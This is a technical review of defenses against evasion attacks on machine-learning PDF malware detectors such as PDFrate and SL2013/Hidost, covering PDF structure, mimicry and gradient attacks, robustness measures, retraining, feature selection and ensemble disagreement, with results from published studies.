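# Defenses Tested Against Evasion of PDF Malware Detectors

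## PDF files, their detectors and how robustness is measured

A PDF malware detector is a program that labels a PDF file malicious or benign before anyone opens it. Detectors that use machine learning learn the difference from labelled examples, and they correctly label more than 99% of ordinary test files. However, attackers can create an evasive file by altering a malicious PDF so that such a detector labels it benign while it still does its harm. Since 2012, researchers have tried to counter evasion by training on evasive files, flagging files on which an ensemble of models disagrees, holding fixed the features that malware cannot do without, training with mathematical guarantees, and describing files in richer ways. Most of these defenses increased false alarms, and later attacks evaded several of them.

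Nearly all these detectors are static, meaning they examine a file without opening it in a reader. Dynamic analysis opens the file on an isolated machine and records what happens. It is harder to fool but much slower, so researchers use it mainly to check results.

### How a PDF file is built

Adobe introduced the Portable Document Format (PDF) in the early 1990s, and it became an international standard in 2008. A PDF file has a header with the version number, a body with the content, a cross-reference table that lists where each piece of content begins, and a trailer that points to the table and the starting point of the document.

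The body of a PDF file is a collection of objects. An object can be a simple value, such as a number, a string or a name (names begin with a slash), or an array or dictionary. A dictionary is a set of entries, each pairing a name with a value. A stream is a dictionary followed by bytes, often compressed, that typically hold page content, an image or a script. Objects can also be numbered, so that any entry in the file can refer to them by number instead of containing them.

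Reading starts at one particular dictionary, the root, and follows the references from there. The references form a graph with loops, because each page refers back to its parent. Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, turned this graph into a tree by keeping only the shortest route from the root to each object. A small malicious file, reduced in this way, might look like this:

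```
Root (object 1)
├── /Type: Catalog
├── /Pages (object 2)
│   ├── /Type: Pages
│   ├── /Count: 1
│   └── /Kids (object 3, the only page)
│       └── /Type: Page
└── /OpenAction
    ├── /S: JavaScript
    └── /JS (object 4, a stream with the script)
        ├── /Filter
        └── /Length
```

A structural path is the chain of names that leads from the root to another object. The script in the example has the path /OpenAction/JS, and the page count has the path /Pages/Count. The tree has eleven such paths in all, and three subtrees hang directly under the root: /Type, /Pages and /OpenAction. (Some papers write /Root at the front of every path.)

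Malicious PDFs usually attack the program that opens them. A script or malformed data triggers a bug in the reader, which lets the attacker's code run. In the example, the /OpenAction entry starts the script as soon as the reader opens the document. Attackers also use /Launch, which starts another program; /XFA, which holds a type of form that can carry scripts; and /EmbeddedFile, which marks an attached file that can be an executable. Alani and Damiani (2026), in *RIT-PDFMal-2026*, list these among the commonly misused keywords but add that most are also common in harmless documents, so the presence of a script does not by itself show that a PDF is malicious.

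Malicious files also differ considerably from one another. In the technical report *Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features*, Smutz and Stavrou (2012) analyzed two files that exploited the same reader bug. One was a 4 MB file that had reached its target by email and included text and fonts the attack did not need. A script triggered the bug, and an object marked as a compressed stream held an encrypted Windows program and a harmless PDF to show the victim. The other was a 2 KB file from web traffic, with its script in a compressed stream labelled as the document's "Creator" metadata. That stream made up 70% of the file, and the attack downloaded the rest of the malware from the internet.

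PDF readers tolerate many errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, point out that many readers decode a stream without a correct /Length entry, so an attacker can delete that entry and the file still works in those readers. The parsers that detectors depend on are often stricter, and a file that the parser cannot read yields no features. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, ran six common parsers and found that each failed on between 238 and 5,971 files.

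### PDFrate and Hidost

A trained detector's only input is a feature vector, a list of numbers or yes/no values that a program extracts from the file. According to Liu and colleagues, research on PDF malware still builds mainly on two ways of extracting this list, PDFrate and Hidost.

Smutz and Stavrou's conference paper of the same title (2012) introduced PDFrate, which searches the raw bytes of a file for text patterns and turns the matches into 202 features. Some features count markers such as /Font, /JavaScript or /JS. Others come from the metadata, like the number of characters in the author field, or describe sizes and positions, like the total number of pixels in all images. For the example file, the counts of /JS and /JavaScript would both be 1 and the count of /Font would be 0. According to the documentation of the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022*,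 a later dataset with similar features, such values work because makers of malware care little about presentation, so their files tend to have little text and few pages, often a single blank one. Malware doesn't need these traits, however, and an attacker can add fonts or a longer title without changing the script.

PDFrate's classifier is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the training data and considers a random selection of features at each branching. Each tree votes malicious or benign, and the share of malicious votes is the file's score. Smutz and Stavrou tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is used in turn to test a model trained on the rest. On 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, with the threshold at half the votes, PDFrate detected 99.8% of the malicious files and raised 4 false alarms. Tong, Li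 and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that only 135 of PDFrate's 202 features are publicly documented. Their tests, like many others, therefore use Mimicus, a reconstruction of PDFrate that has only those 135 features.

The detector of Šrndić and Laskov, which later papers call SL2013, uses structural paths as features. Each feature is 1 if a certain path occurs in the file and 0 otherwise. They also tried counts and frequencies, but binary values did slightly better. Their corpus of 658,763 files contained over 9 million different paths, and they kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. They deliberately did not pick the paths that best separate benign and malicious files, since that would have given attackers an easy list of paths to add. Paths typical of benign files included /Metadata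 and /Pages/Count, while those typical of malicious files included /OpenAction/JS and /Names/JavaScript.

SL2013's main classifier is a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. It missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and wrongly flagged 10 of 90,834 benign ones, a false positive rate of 0.011%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.0001%, which does not match its table.) In further experiments, detection fell to 95.3% on malware two months newer than the training data. The false positive rate also depends heavily on which benign files are in the test. When the test contained only files with directly embedded JavaScript, the detector flagged 12 of 906 benign files, or 1.3%.

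Hidost, the successor of SL2013, merges paths that mean the same thing, such as two font entries that differ only in a label chosen by the program that wrote the file. This shrinks the feature set and leaves fewer unusual paths in which to hide a payload. Tong and colleagues used 961 Hidost features with a support vector machine, while Chen and colleagues extracted 3,514 from their own training files and used them with a neural network. In the literature, "Hidost" therefore often refers to a feature set rather than one fixed detector.

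The two families have different weaknesses. PDFrate can handle malformed files because it does very little parsing, but it does not unpack objects inside compressed streams. Hidost unpacks these objects but depends on its parser to read the file correctly.

### Evasion attacks

Mimicry adds benign-looking content to a malicious file. In the example, an attacker might insert a /Metadata subtree and a few pages of ordinary text while leaving /OpenAction unchanged. Reverse mimicry inserts a malicious payload into a benign file and changes the file as little as possible, so nearly everything in the feature vector comes from benign content.

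A gradient attack uses the detector's internal parameters to compute which change to the feature vector would lower the malicious score fastest, makes that change, and repeats. A genetic search uses only the score. It produces many random variants of a malicious file, keeps the most promising ones, and varies them again. EvadeML, the best-known tool of this kind, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in the PDF.

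The attacker's knowledge of the detector matters as much as the attack method. Šrndić and Laskov's *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* sets out several scenarios against PDFrate that differ in what the attacker knows. Keeping details secret gave PDFrate only limited protection, because an outsider could use the published descriptions to reconstruct part of the features, imitate the training procedure and obtain some of the training files. The most informative test of a defense is therefore an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defense.

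### Attacks on files and attacks on numbers

Tong and colleagues distinguish realizable attacks from feature-space attacks, a distinction used throughout the literature. A realizable attack produces, or could directly produce, a working malicious file. A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly, whether or not a working file could match the result. For instance, if an attack on the example changes the value for /OpenAction/JS from 1 to 0, the vector looks far more benign, but a file that matched it would no longer run its script from /OpenAction.

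Feature-space attacks usually limit or penalize the size of the change, on the assumption that a small change leaves the malware intact, but size is a poor guide in PDFs. Tong and colleagues observe that an attacker can insert a lot of inert content, which greatly changes the feature values, without affecting the malicious function, whereas removing a single JavaScript tag may destroy it. Researchers still use feature-space attacks because they are fast and mathematically convenient, and almost all robust training methods need an attack they can run many times.

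Chen and colleagues ran a gradient attack with no limit on insertions and deletions against several neural networks, which on average detected only 0.62% of the altered feature vectors. When the researchers built real PDFs from those vectors by inserting or deleting the corresponding objects, the networks detected 94.25% of the files. Testing only on feature vectors can therefore underestimate a defense's robustness. It can also overestimate it, since training against unrealistic vectors may leave a detector open to attacks that work on actual files.

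Even an attack that edits real files may break them, so researchers open each altered file in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that records suspicious behavior such as unexpected network traffic. They usually use a program called Cuckoo. Chen and colleagues ran it on 32 virtual machines with Windows XP and Adobe Acrobat Reader 8.1.1, because old malware needs old software. When Tong and colleagues put 500 published reverse-mimicry files through Cuckoo, only 376 showed malicious behavior. If the other 124 really were harmless, a detector that passed them as benign would have scored lower than it deserved without this check.

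The sandbox may miss malware that needs a different version of the PDF reader, and it is too slow to use at every step of training. Tests with realizable attacks therefore tend to be small. The EvadeML experiments used 500 starting files, selected from 10,980 malicious samples because Cuckoo recognized them reliably. Tong and colleagues used 100 of these for testing, so each file accounts for one percentage point of the result.

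### Estimated and verified robust accuracy

The false positive rate is the share of benign files that a detector wrongly classifies as malicious. Chen and colleagues measure robustness on malicious files in two ways. Estimated robust accuracy is the share of malicious samples that the detector still catches under a particular attack. Tong and colleagues call their version of this measure evasion robustness. Verified robust accuracy is the share of malicious samples for which a mathematical proof shows that the detector catches every version within a stated bound, such as all those made by inserting content into any one subtree under the root.

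For the same files and the same bound, the verified figure can never exceed the estimated one. Let B(x) be the set of all versions of a malicious file x that the bound allows. If a proof covers x, the detector labels every member of B(x) malicious. An attack that respects the bound can only produce a member of B(x), so it must fail on x. Every verified file thus also counts as a survivor of the attack, but some survivors have no proof. Ten invented files illustrate the gap:

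| Files | Evasive version within the bound | Proof | Attack | Verified | Survives the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | none exists | succeeds | fails | yes | yes |
| 6–7 | none exists | fails, method too coarse | fails | no | yes |
| 8 | exists | fails | fails to find it | no | yes |
| 9–10 | exists | fails | finds it | no | no |

The verified robust accuracy is 50% (5 of 10 files), and the estimated robust accuracy is 80%. The true share of files with no evasive version is 70%, which neither method can establish by itself. Files 6 and 7 make the verified figure too low, and file 8 makes the estimated figure too high.

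Estimated and verified robust accuracy can differ widely. Chen and colleagues retrained one neural network on altered samples and tested it against a gradient attack that could insert content into one subtree. Its estimated robust accuracy was 84.6%, but its verified robust accuracy was 0%. A further result suggests that the estimate was high largely because the attack was weak. When the attack could insert content into all 42 subtrees, the estimate rose to 94.7%. Every evasive vector from the one-subtree test was still available, so the attack must have missed some that it had found before.

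A failed robustness proof does not mean that a dangerous file exists, because the set B(x) may contain versions that no longer work as malware. A successful proof covers only versions inside the bound, so an attack outside it can still reduce the estimated robust accuracy to zero.

### Why a small rise in false positives matters

Unlike real traffic, test sets often contain about as many malicious files as benign ones. Suppose 100,000 files pass through a mail server, 300 of them are malicious, and the detector catches all 300. The table applies three false positive rates that Chen and colleagues measured to this example, one for an ordinary neural network and two for networks hardened against evasion.

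| False positive rate | False alarms among 99,700 benign files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 70 | 81% |
| 0.56% | 558 | 35% |
| 1.89% | 1,884 | 14% |

An increase of half a percentage point in the false positive rate makes most alarms false, even though it looks small next to a large gain in robustness. The share of malicious files matters just as much. Alani and Damiani cite a 2019 survey that found that about 2% of some 2 million scholarly PDFs were malicious. At that share, a false positive rate of 0.56% would still leave nearly four in five alarms correct.

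Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate on 100,000 PDFs, nearly all taken from about six days of traffic on a university network. PDFrate detected all 297 malicious files but also flagged 243 benign ones, so 45% of its alarms were false. The false positive rate was 0.244%, three times the rate in cross-validation. When the researchers required 80% of the votes for an alarm, false alarms fell to 21, but PDFrate missed 20 malicious files.

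Small test sets also make such rates hard to measure. Chen and colleagues had 2,698 benign test files, so the difference between 0.07% and 0.56% is about 13 files.

### The Contagio collection

Most of the defenses were trained and tested on files from Contagio, a blog that shares malware samples with researchers. On 24 March 2013, Contagio posted 16,800 clean and 11,960 malicious files, including about 9,000 clean and 11,000 malicious PDFs. The numbers differ from paper to paper, partly because researchers discard files they cannot parse. Chen and colleagues used 8,994 benign and 10,344 malicious files, while Tong and colleagues used 8,935 benign and 10,862 malicious files. The malicious PDFs come from attacks through websites and from attachments in targeted emails. Many are older than the 2013 post, since Smutz and Stavrou had already trained PDFrate on Contagio files in 2012.

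Contagio is repetitive as well as old. Alani and Damiani report that the makers of CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 found 44% duplicate entries in it, and that 74% of its malicious samples exploited only JavaScript and the /OpenAction entry. In an earlier count, Smutz and Stavrou grouped 4,802 of the malicious files by the names that five virus scanners gave them and got only 812 variants. A random split therefore puts close variants of the training files into the test set, which makes an accuracy above 99% easier to reach than on unfamiliar malware.

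The labels also reflect a narrow definition of harm. Smutz and Stavrou counted a PDF as malicious only if it exploited a software bug and ran code, so they treated a document that only lured its reader to a dangerous link as benign. Newer collections at least contain more recent samples. The one that Alani and Damiani published in 2026 has 24,337 usable files, with malicious samples gathered between 2017 and 2025.

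## 2012–2015: the first retraining and feature-selection defenses

PDFrate's developers published the first countermeasure in the 2012 paper that introduced the detector. That September, Smutz opened PDFrate to the public as a website, according to the blog post *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012). Anyone, including an attacker, could submit a file and see its score.

### Altering the training data

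Smutz and Stavrou assumed an attacker who knows which features matter most to PDFrate and what values they usually have in benign files. Six features stood out in their ranking: the counts of /Font, /JavaScript and /JS markers, the difference between the numbers of "stream" and "endstream" markers, the position of the last layout box, and the total number of pixels in all images. To simulate mimicry, they replaced these six values in the feature vectors of malicious files with random numbers from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the benign files. They did not build actual PDFs, and they acknowledged that some of the altered vectors might be illogical.

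Changing the /Font count alone raised PDFrate's error rate from 0.14% to 12.26%, and changing all six features raised it to 22.30%. Half of the test vectors were benign and unchanged, so an overall error of 22.30% means PDFrate missed roughly 45% of the malicious ones.

Dropping the six features changed by the simulated attack raised the error on ordinary files to only 0.29%, because the other 196 features were still enough to separate most files. However, this discards useful information and helps only if the defender knows which features the attacker will change. Smutz and Stavrou preferred to keep the features but make the classifier depend on them less. They applied their simulated attack to a small share of the malicious training vectors, kept the label malicious, and retrained the random forest. Because some of the training malware now had benign-looking values for these six features,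 the trees had to rely more on other features.

| Share of malicious training vectors altered | Error on ordinary files | Error under simulated mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% | 26.12% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 14.11% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% | 1.80% |
| 1% | 0.16% | 1.13% |
| 10% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 2.06% | 0.12% |

(The 26.12% in the top row comes from a separate run of the same six-feature attack. The runs differ because the replacement values are random.)

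Altering 1% of the malicious vectors, or about 45 in each round of cross-validation, removed most of the attack's effect and added only about two errors per 10,000 ordinary files. Smutz and Stavrou did not separate these errors into false alarms and missed malware, so the number of added false alarms is unknown. When they altered every malicious vector, the forest had no unaltered malware to learn from, and its error on ordinary files rose to 2.06%. Their technical report, which used only 135 features, gives similar results. Altering 1% of the malicious vectors in that version reduced the error under mimicry from 25.68% to 1.17%.

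The same procedure produced both the altered training vectors and the attack in the test, so the experiment behind these figures showed only that the forest could learn to recognize an attack from examples of it.

### Mimicus and the attack on the deployed PDFrate

Two years later, Šrndić and Laskov attacked the PDFrate website with real files. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, they named each scenario after what the attacker knows well, using F for the features, T for the training data, and C for the classifier and its parameters. This gives eight scenarios, from O (little knowledge of any of them) to FTC. They tested the four that include F because they knew of no good way to attack without knowledge of the features.

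In the scenarios without the training data (T), the attacker used about 10,000 other files. The malicious files came from the scanning service VirusTotal, and the benign ones came from web searches. In the scenarios without the classifier (C), the attacker trained a support vector machine (SVM) instead of PDFrate's random forest.

The researchers wrote the open-source tool Mimicus to carry out the attacks. It extracts PDFrate's published features and can change 68 of them, a third of the full set. It can raise or lower 35 of these but only raise the other 33. Mimicus adds text that PDFrate's pattern search counts but PDF readers ignore, so the malicious part of the file stays intact. Many features depend on one another, so the finished file rarely has exactly the values that the attack computed. For one file, the attack computed a size of −426,760 bytes, but the finished file was 26,782 bytes.

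Mimicus includes two attacks. The mimicry attack copies as many feature values as it can from a benign file to a malicious one. It does this with 30 different benign files and keeps the version that best evades the attacker's own classifier. The other attack, GD-KDE (gradient descent and kernel density estimation), changes the feature vector x step by step to minimize

g(x) − w · p(x)

Here g(x) is the classifier's score, which is positive for malicious files, p(x) is the estimated density of benign files around x, and w sets the weight of the density term. Lowering g(x) moves the vector toward the benign side of the boundary. The density term keeps it close to real benign files, since a classifier may give low scores to vectors that resemble no real file. GD-KDE needs a score that changes smoothly, but a random forest's score changes in jumps. Šrndić and Laskov therefore ran GD-KDE against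 the substitute SVM and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate.

The attacks started with 100 malicious Contagio files that PDFrate had already seen in training, which made evasion harder. Before the attacks, 97 files scored 100%. Afterwards, the median score was 28–42% for mimicry, depending on the scenario, and 29–34% for GD-KDE. In every case except mimicry in scenario F, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%, so a detector with a 50% threshold would have classified them as benign. The analysis service Wepawet confirmed that the files were still malicious. Lowering the threshold to counter the mimicry attack in scenario FTC would have raised the false positive rate to 7%.

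The attacker gained surprisingly little from knowing more than the features. The GD-KDE attack in scenario F came within about 6 percentage points of the best attack, mimicry in scenario FTC, even though its substitute SVM was only 61% accurate on the Contagio files.

Anyone who knows what to look for can easily recognize files made with Mimicus. But Šrndić and Laskov believed that an attacker could hide the changes from a check designed for Mimicus by rewriting the existing content instead of adding text.

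### Vaccination against the wrong attack

Šrndić and Laskov also tested the 2012 countermeasure, which they called vaccination. They did not know whether the website used it, so they ran this test on their own random forest, trained on Contagio.

Šrndić and Laskov first repeated Smutz and Stavrou's simulated mimicry attack, using ten features instead of six. The attack was slightly more damaging on feature vectors than in the original paper, but it had little effect when they turned the vectors into real files. Mimicus could change only five of the ten features, and changing several at once unintentionally altered others. Smutz and Stavrou had therefore designed their defense against an attack that hardly worked on actual PDFs.

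Vaccination with this simulated attack protected the forest against the same attack, but not against the mimicry attack from scenario FTC, which reduced accuracy to below 10%. When Šrndić and Laskov vaccinated the forest with examples of the mimicry attack instead, it resisted that attack. They concluded that vaccination works against any attack the defender correctly anticipates, but that correct anticipation is unrealistic in practice. They did not test whether training on mimicry would also help against GD-KDE, a related attack. Mimicus files became a common test for later defenses, including one that scores files by how much the members of an ensemble disagree.

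### Selecting features that are hard to evade

Šrndić and Laskov also suggested spreading the decision over as many features as possible, so that an attacker has to change more of them. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020, first published in a journal in 2015), Zhang, Chan and colleagues instead measured the attacker's effort directly and used it to choose the features.

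Ordinary feature selection looks for a small set of features that still classifies accurately. This can make evasion easier, because the attacker may need fewer changes to fool a classifier with fewer features. Zhang and colleagues select a fixed number of features by maximizing

G(θ) + λS(θ)

where θ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep. G(θ) is the accuracy on ordinary files, and S(θ) is the average number of changes a malicious sample needs, at a minimum, to pass as benign. The parameter λ sets how much this effort counts, after scaling so that the highest effort among the candidate sets equals 1.

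Suppose one feature set gives 99.5% accuracy and an attacker needs two changes to evade it, while another gives 99.2% and requires ten. With λ = 0.9, the value used for PDFs, the totals are 0.995 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.175 and 0.992 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.892. The second total is higher, so the method would select that set despite its slightly lower accuracy.

The PDF experiment started with 114 features, each the count of one keyword in the file. The program left out each feature in turn, trained an SVM on the rest, attacked it and calculated the total. It then permanently removed the feature whose absence gave the highest total, and repeated the process. Reducing 114 features to 23 this way requires evaluating 6,279 sets, each with training and simulated attacks in five-fold cross-validation. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable because feature selection usually takes place before deployment,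 but they list the amount of computation as an open problem.

Their simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any. The attack edited feature vectors rather than files, but this rule made it more realistic than Smutz and Stavrou's random values, which could erase the traces of a script that the malware needed.

The researchers had 5,591 benign and 5,993 malicious files and ran the experiment ten times, each time with 500 files for training and 500 for testing. They compared their method with ordinary feature selection for sets of 23, 46, 68 and 91 features, while the attacker added up to 50 keywords to each malicious file. On average, the SVM detected more of the altered malware when it used the features chosen by their method, without performing significantly worse on unaltered files.

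But the results varied a lot between runs. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier, only a few differences were statistically significant. Against an attacker who had only a substitute classifier, the improvement was significant for 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than three keywords, but not consistently for 91 features. All detection rates were measured at a false positive rate of 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a mail server with 99,700 benign files.

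The method mainly kept keywords that are more frequent in malicious files. An attacker who can only add content cannot lower these counts but can easily raise the counts of keywords typical of benign files. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that preferring features with low values in benign files might give similar protection without simulated attacks.

They also tested whether spreading a classifier's weights more evenly makes evasion harder, as earlier work had assumed. Across 200 linear classifiers, the evenness of the weights had almost no correlation with the number of changes an attacker needed. They ran this test on spam, so the result may not hold for PDFs, but it gives little support for evening out weights for its own sake.

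### Combining structure and content

Assuming that attackers can only add keywords does little to protect a detector if it does not extract the malicious ones. *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* (Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto, 2013) introduced reverse mimicry and showed that it easily defeats detectors that examine only a file's structure. For example, such a detector can miss a malicious PDF embedded in a benign one if it does not open the embedded file.

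Two years later, Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2015), in *A Structural and Content-based Approach for a Precise and Robust Detection*, presented a detector that uses both the structure and the content of a PDF. Later papers call it Slayer NEO. Maiorca and Biggio (2017), in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, explain that its predecessor, Slayer, relied on a simple text search for keywords. Slayer NEO uses the parser PeePDF to examine embedded files, multiple versions of a document and objects inside streams. It uses a second tool, Origami, to check the file's integrity. Its classifier, AdaBoost, combines many simple models, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

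Slayer NEO's developers tested it on reverse mimicry, using embedded programs, embedded PDFs and injected JavaScript, and reported a significant improvement over detectors based on structure alone. Maiorca and Biggio later tested it on 500 files for each type of attack. According to a 2018 survey by Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, Slayer NEO performed well on embedded PDFs, but no detector in the comparison caught all reverse-mimicry files. The result on embedded PDFs fits the design, since the detector can extract an embedded PDF and examine it as a separate file.

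Vaccination was the only defense from this period to face an attack that its designers had not planned for, and it failed almost completely. The period's evidence that a defense fitted to one expected attack fails against another therefore comes from a single type of classifier trained on Contagio. The feature sets of Zhang and colleagues depend just as heavily on the assumption that attackers can only add content, and they did not test what happens when that assumption is wrong. Later researchers tried to rely less on guessing by repeatedly attacking the detector and retraining it on the results, as *Malware Detection in PDF Files Using Machine Learning* describes for an SVM.

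## 2016: flagging files on which an ensemble disagrees

Vaccination failed when the attack differed from the one the defender had expected. PDFrate's developers, Smutz and Stavrou, next tried a defense that does not depend on predicting the attack. In *When a Tree Falls* (2016), they had the detector label a file "uncertain" when the trees in its random forest disagree about it. This method, called mutual agreement analysis, can warn an operator that a prediction may be wrong, but it does not make the forest classify evasive files correctly.

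### Measuring agreement

The trees in PDFrate's forest rely on different features because of the random selections made during training. They still mostly agree on a file that resembles the training data, since most combinations of features lead to the same answer. On an unfamiliar file, they extrapolate in different ways. For example, if an attacker adds many fonts to a malicious file but leaves its script unchanged, trees that mainly use the font count may vote benign, while trees that mainly use the count of /JS markers may vote malicious.

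Smutz and Stavrou compared 25 of the forest's 1,000 trees across nine evasion attacks and found none that was always better or always worse than the forest's average. A defender therefore can't simply keep the trees that resist evasion.

If v is the share of trees that vote malicious, the mutual agreement is

A = 2|v − 0.5|

A is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. If 70% of the votes on a file are malicious, A = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If 90% are, A = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Smutz and Stavrou (2015) explain A in their technical report *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* as the share of votes left after opposing votes cancel out. With 900 malicious and 100 benign votes, 100 on each side cancel, which leaves 800 of 1,000.

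Smutz and Stavrou usually set the threshold at A = 0.5, so a file is uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the trees vote malicious. A file with 70% malicious votes would be uncertain, and one with 90% would be malicious. An ordinary majority vote gives a file with 49% malicious votes the same label as a file with none.

The detector has to count the votes anyway, so A takes no extra computation. It also adds no information to the score. The method only replaces the single cutoff at 50% with two, at 25% and 75%, and the operator must decide what to do with the files in between.

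### Results on ordinary files

Smutz and Stavrou collected 110,000 PDFs from web and email traffic on a real network and labelled them by running many antivirus engines months later. They randomly set aside 10,000 files for retraining and tested on the other 100,000, of which 273 were malicious. They used two versions of PDFrate, one trained on 10,000 Contagio files and the other, the University detector, trained on over 100,000 files whose exact list is not public.

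| Detector and files | Benign | Uncertain, under 50% of votes | Uncertain, 50% or more | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio, benign files | 98,076 | 1,408 | 203 | 40 |
| Contagio, malicious files | 0 | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| University, benign files | 99,217 | 360 | 95 | 55 |
| University, malicious files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

Both detectors gave every malicious file at least half the votes, so the uncertain range caught no malware here that a majority vote would have missed. But it reduced the number of benign files labelled malicious, from 150 to 55 for the University detector and from 243 to 40 for the Contagio detector.

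However, someone still has to examine the uncertain files. An operator who checked every file the University detector labelled uncertain or malicious would look at 783 files, 35% of them malicious. With a majority vote, the operator would look at 423 files, 65% of them malicious. For the Contagio detector, adding the uncertain files would raise the workload from 516 files to 1,924.

The technical report describes a harder test on 12,000 PDFs, half of them malicious, that users first uploaded to VirusTotal between November 2013 and October 2014. Smutz and Stavrou counted a file as malicious if at least three antivirus engines flagged it. The table shows the error rates under a majority vote, followed by the rates with the uncertain range, which count only confident errors.

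| Detector | Uncertain files | Malware labelled benign | Benign files labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3.68% | 3.57% → 1.58% | 0.22% → 0.08% |
| Contagio | 18.9% | 34.8% → 14.0% | 1.37% → 0.17% |

The Contagio detector confidently labelled 841 of the 6,000 malicious files benign, although Smutz and Stavrou suspected that attackers were not trying to evade PDFrate at the time. High agreement among the trees therefore does not guarantee that a file resembles the training data, because they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The uncertain range included 128 of the 228 files that a majority vote would have misclassified for the University detector, and 1,318 of 2,169 for the Contagio detector. Disagreement was also not clearly connected to new exploits. The most common exploit among the uncertain files used a bug known since 2010.

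Smutz and Stavrou suggest that operators could use the share of uncertain files to estimate a detector's error rate without knowing the true labels. For the Contagio detector, 18.9% of files were uncertain and the error rate was 18.1%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 851 errors outside the uncertain range nearly offset the 947 files inside it that had the correct majority label. For the University detector, the estimate was about twice the actual error rate of 1.9%. A successful evasion attack would make the estimate worse, because it adds errors without adding uncertain files.

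The method did better on unfamiliar Android malware. Smutz and Stavrou trained a random forest on features from Drebin, an Android malware detector, leaving out one malware family at a time. On average, the forest labelled 75.2% of the omitted family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, while Drebin's original SVM had detected 50.6%. But the forest also labelled about 4.5% of benign apps uncertain.

### Retraining on the flagged files

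The uncertain files can also show which new examples would improve the detector most. The Contagio detector labelled 200 of the 10,000 network files set aside for retraining as uncertain or malicious. A majority vote would have misclassified 57 of the 200, including 14 malicious files. Smutz and Stavrou added the 200 files to the Contagio training data with their correct labels and retrained the detector. For comparison, they trained versions with random selections from the 10,000 files and with all of them.

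| Local files added | Benign files uncertain | Benign files labelled malicious | Malicious files uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,611 | 40 | 19 |
| 2,500 at random | 363 | 32 | 18 |
| 5,000 at random | 271 | 12 | 18 |
| 7,500 at random | 218 | 7 | 18 |
| 200 flagged | 209 | 12 | 21 |
| All 10,000 | 182 | 5 | 18 |

Retraining on the 200 flagged files reduced the number of uncertain benign files almost as much as retraining on all 10,000, with one-fiftieth of the labelling work. But the retraining and test files came from the same traffic, so the result shows how quickly a detector adapts to one network, not how well it resists evasion.

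The paper's best-known figures, from the last row of this table, are for the detector retrained on all 10,000 local files. Smutz and Stavrou write in their conclusion that only 0.2% of files were uncertain and that setting these aside reduced the false positive rate from 0.053% to 0.0050%. For the original Contagio detector, 1.6% of files were uncertain, and setting them aside reduced the false positive rate from 0.244% to 0.040%.

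The original detector gave all 273 malicious files at least half the votes. After retraining, 14 of them fell just below half. A majority vote would have missed those 14 and detected only 95% of the files, but the uncertain range still caught them. In their conclusion, Smutz and Stavrou also report this as a rise in the detection rate from 95% to 100%, although the 95% was a side effect of retraining. They consider the drop in votes harmless because the 14 files were already close to 50%.

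Retraining on flagged files also lets an attacker know which files are likely to enter the training data. Smutz and Stavrou saw no obvious way to exploit this but did not test it.

### Nine evasion attacks

Smutz and Stavrou tested the method on nine attacks from two earlier projects, with 100 malicious files for each. They made six sets of files with Mimicus, whose scenarios are named after what the attacker knows: the features (F), the training data (T) and the classifier (C). Maiorca and colleagues supplied the other three sets, which were reverse-mimicry attacks with an embedded program, an embedded PDF or an injected script.

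| Attack | Detector | Labelled benign by majority vote | Labelled benign with uncertain range | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, F | Contagio | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Mimicry, FC | Contagio | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Mimicry, FT | Contagio | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Mimicry, FTC | Contagio | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| GD-KDE, F | Contagio | 99 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| GD-KDE, FT | Contagio | 99 | 4 | 95 | 1 |
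| Embedded program | Contagio | 99 | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Embedded PDF | Contagio | 100 | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Injected script | Contagio | 97 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Embedded program | University | 4 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Embedded PDF | University | 100 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Injected script | University | 22 | 0 | 77 | 23 |

Against Mimicus, the uncertain range worked well unless the attacker knew everything about the detector. In scenario FTC, where the attacker did, the mimicry attack got 33 of 100 files labelled benign. When Smutz and Stavrou gave the same 100 files to the University detector, whose training data the attacker did not have, only 7 were labelled benign. They therefore recommend that operators keep their training data secret, for example by adding files from their own network.

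Reverse mimicry was much more effective. Even with the uncertain range, the Contagio detector labelled 200 of the 300 files (67%) benign. Tong and colleagues' sandbox test later suggested that some of these files may not have been working malware.

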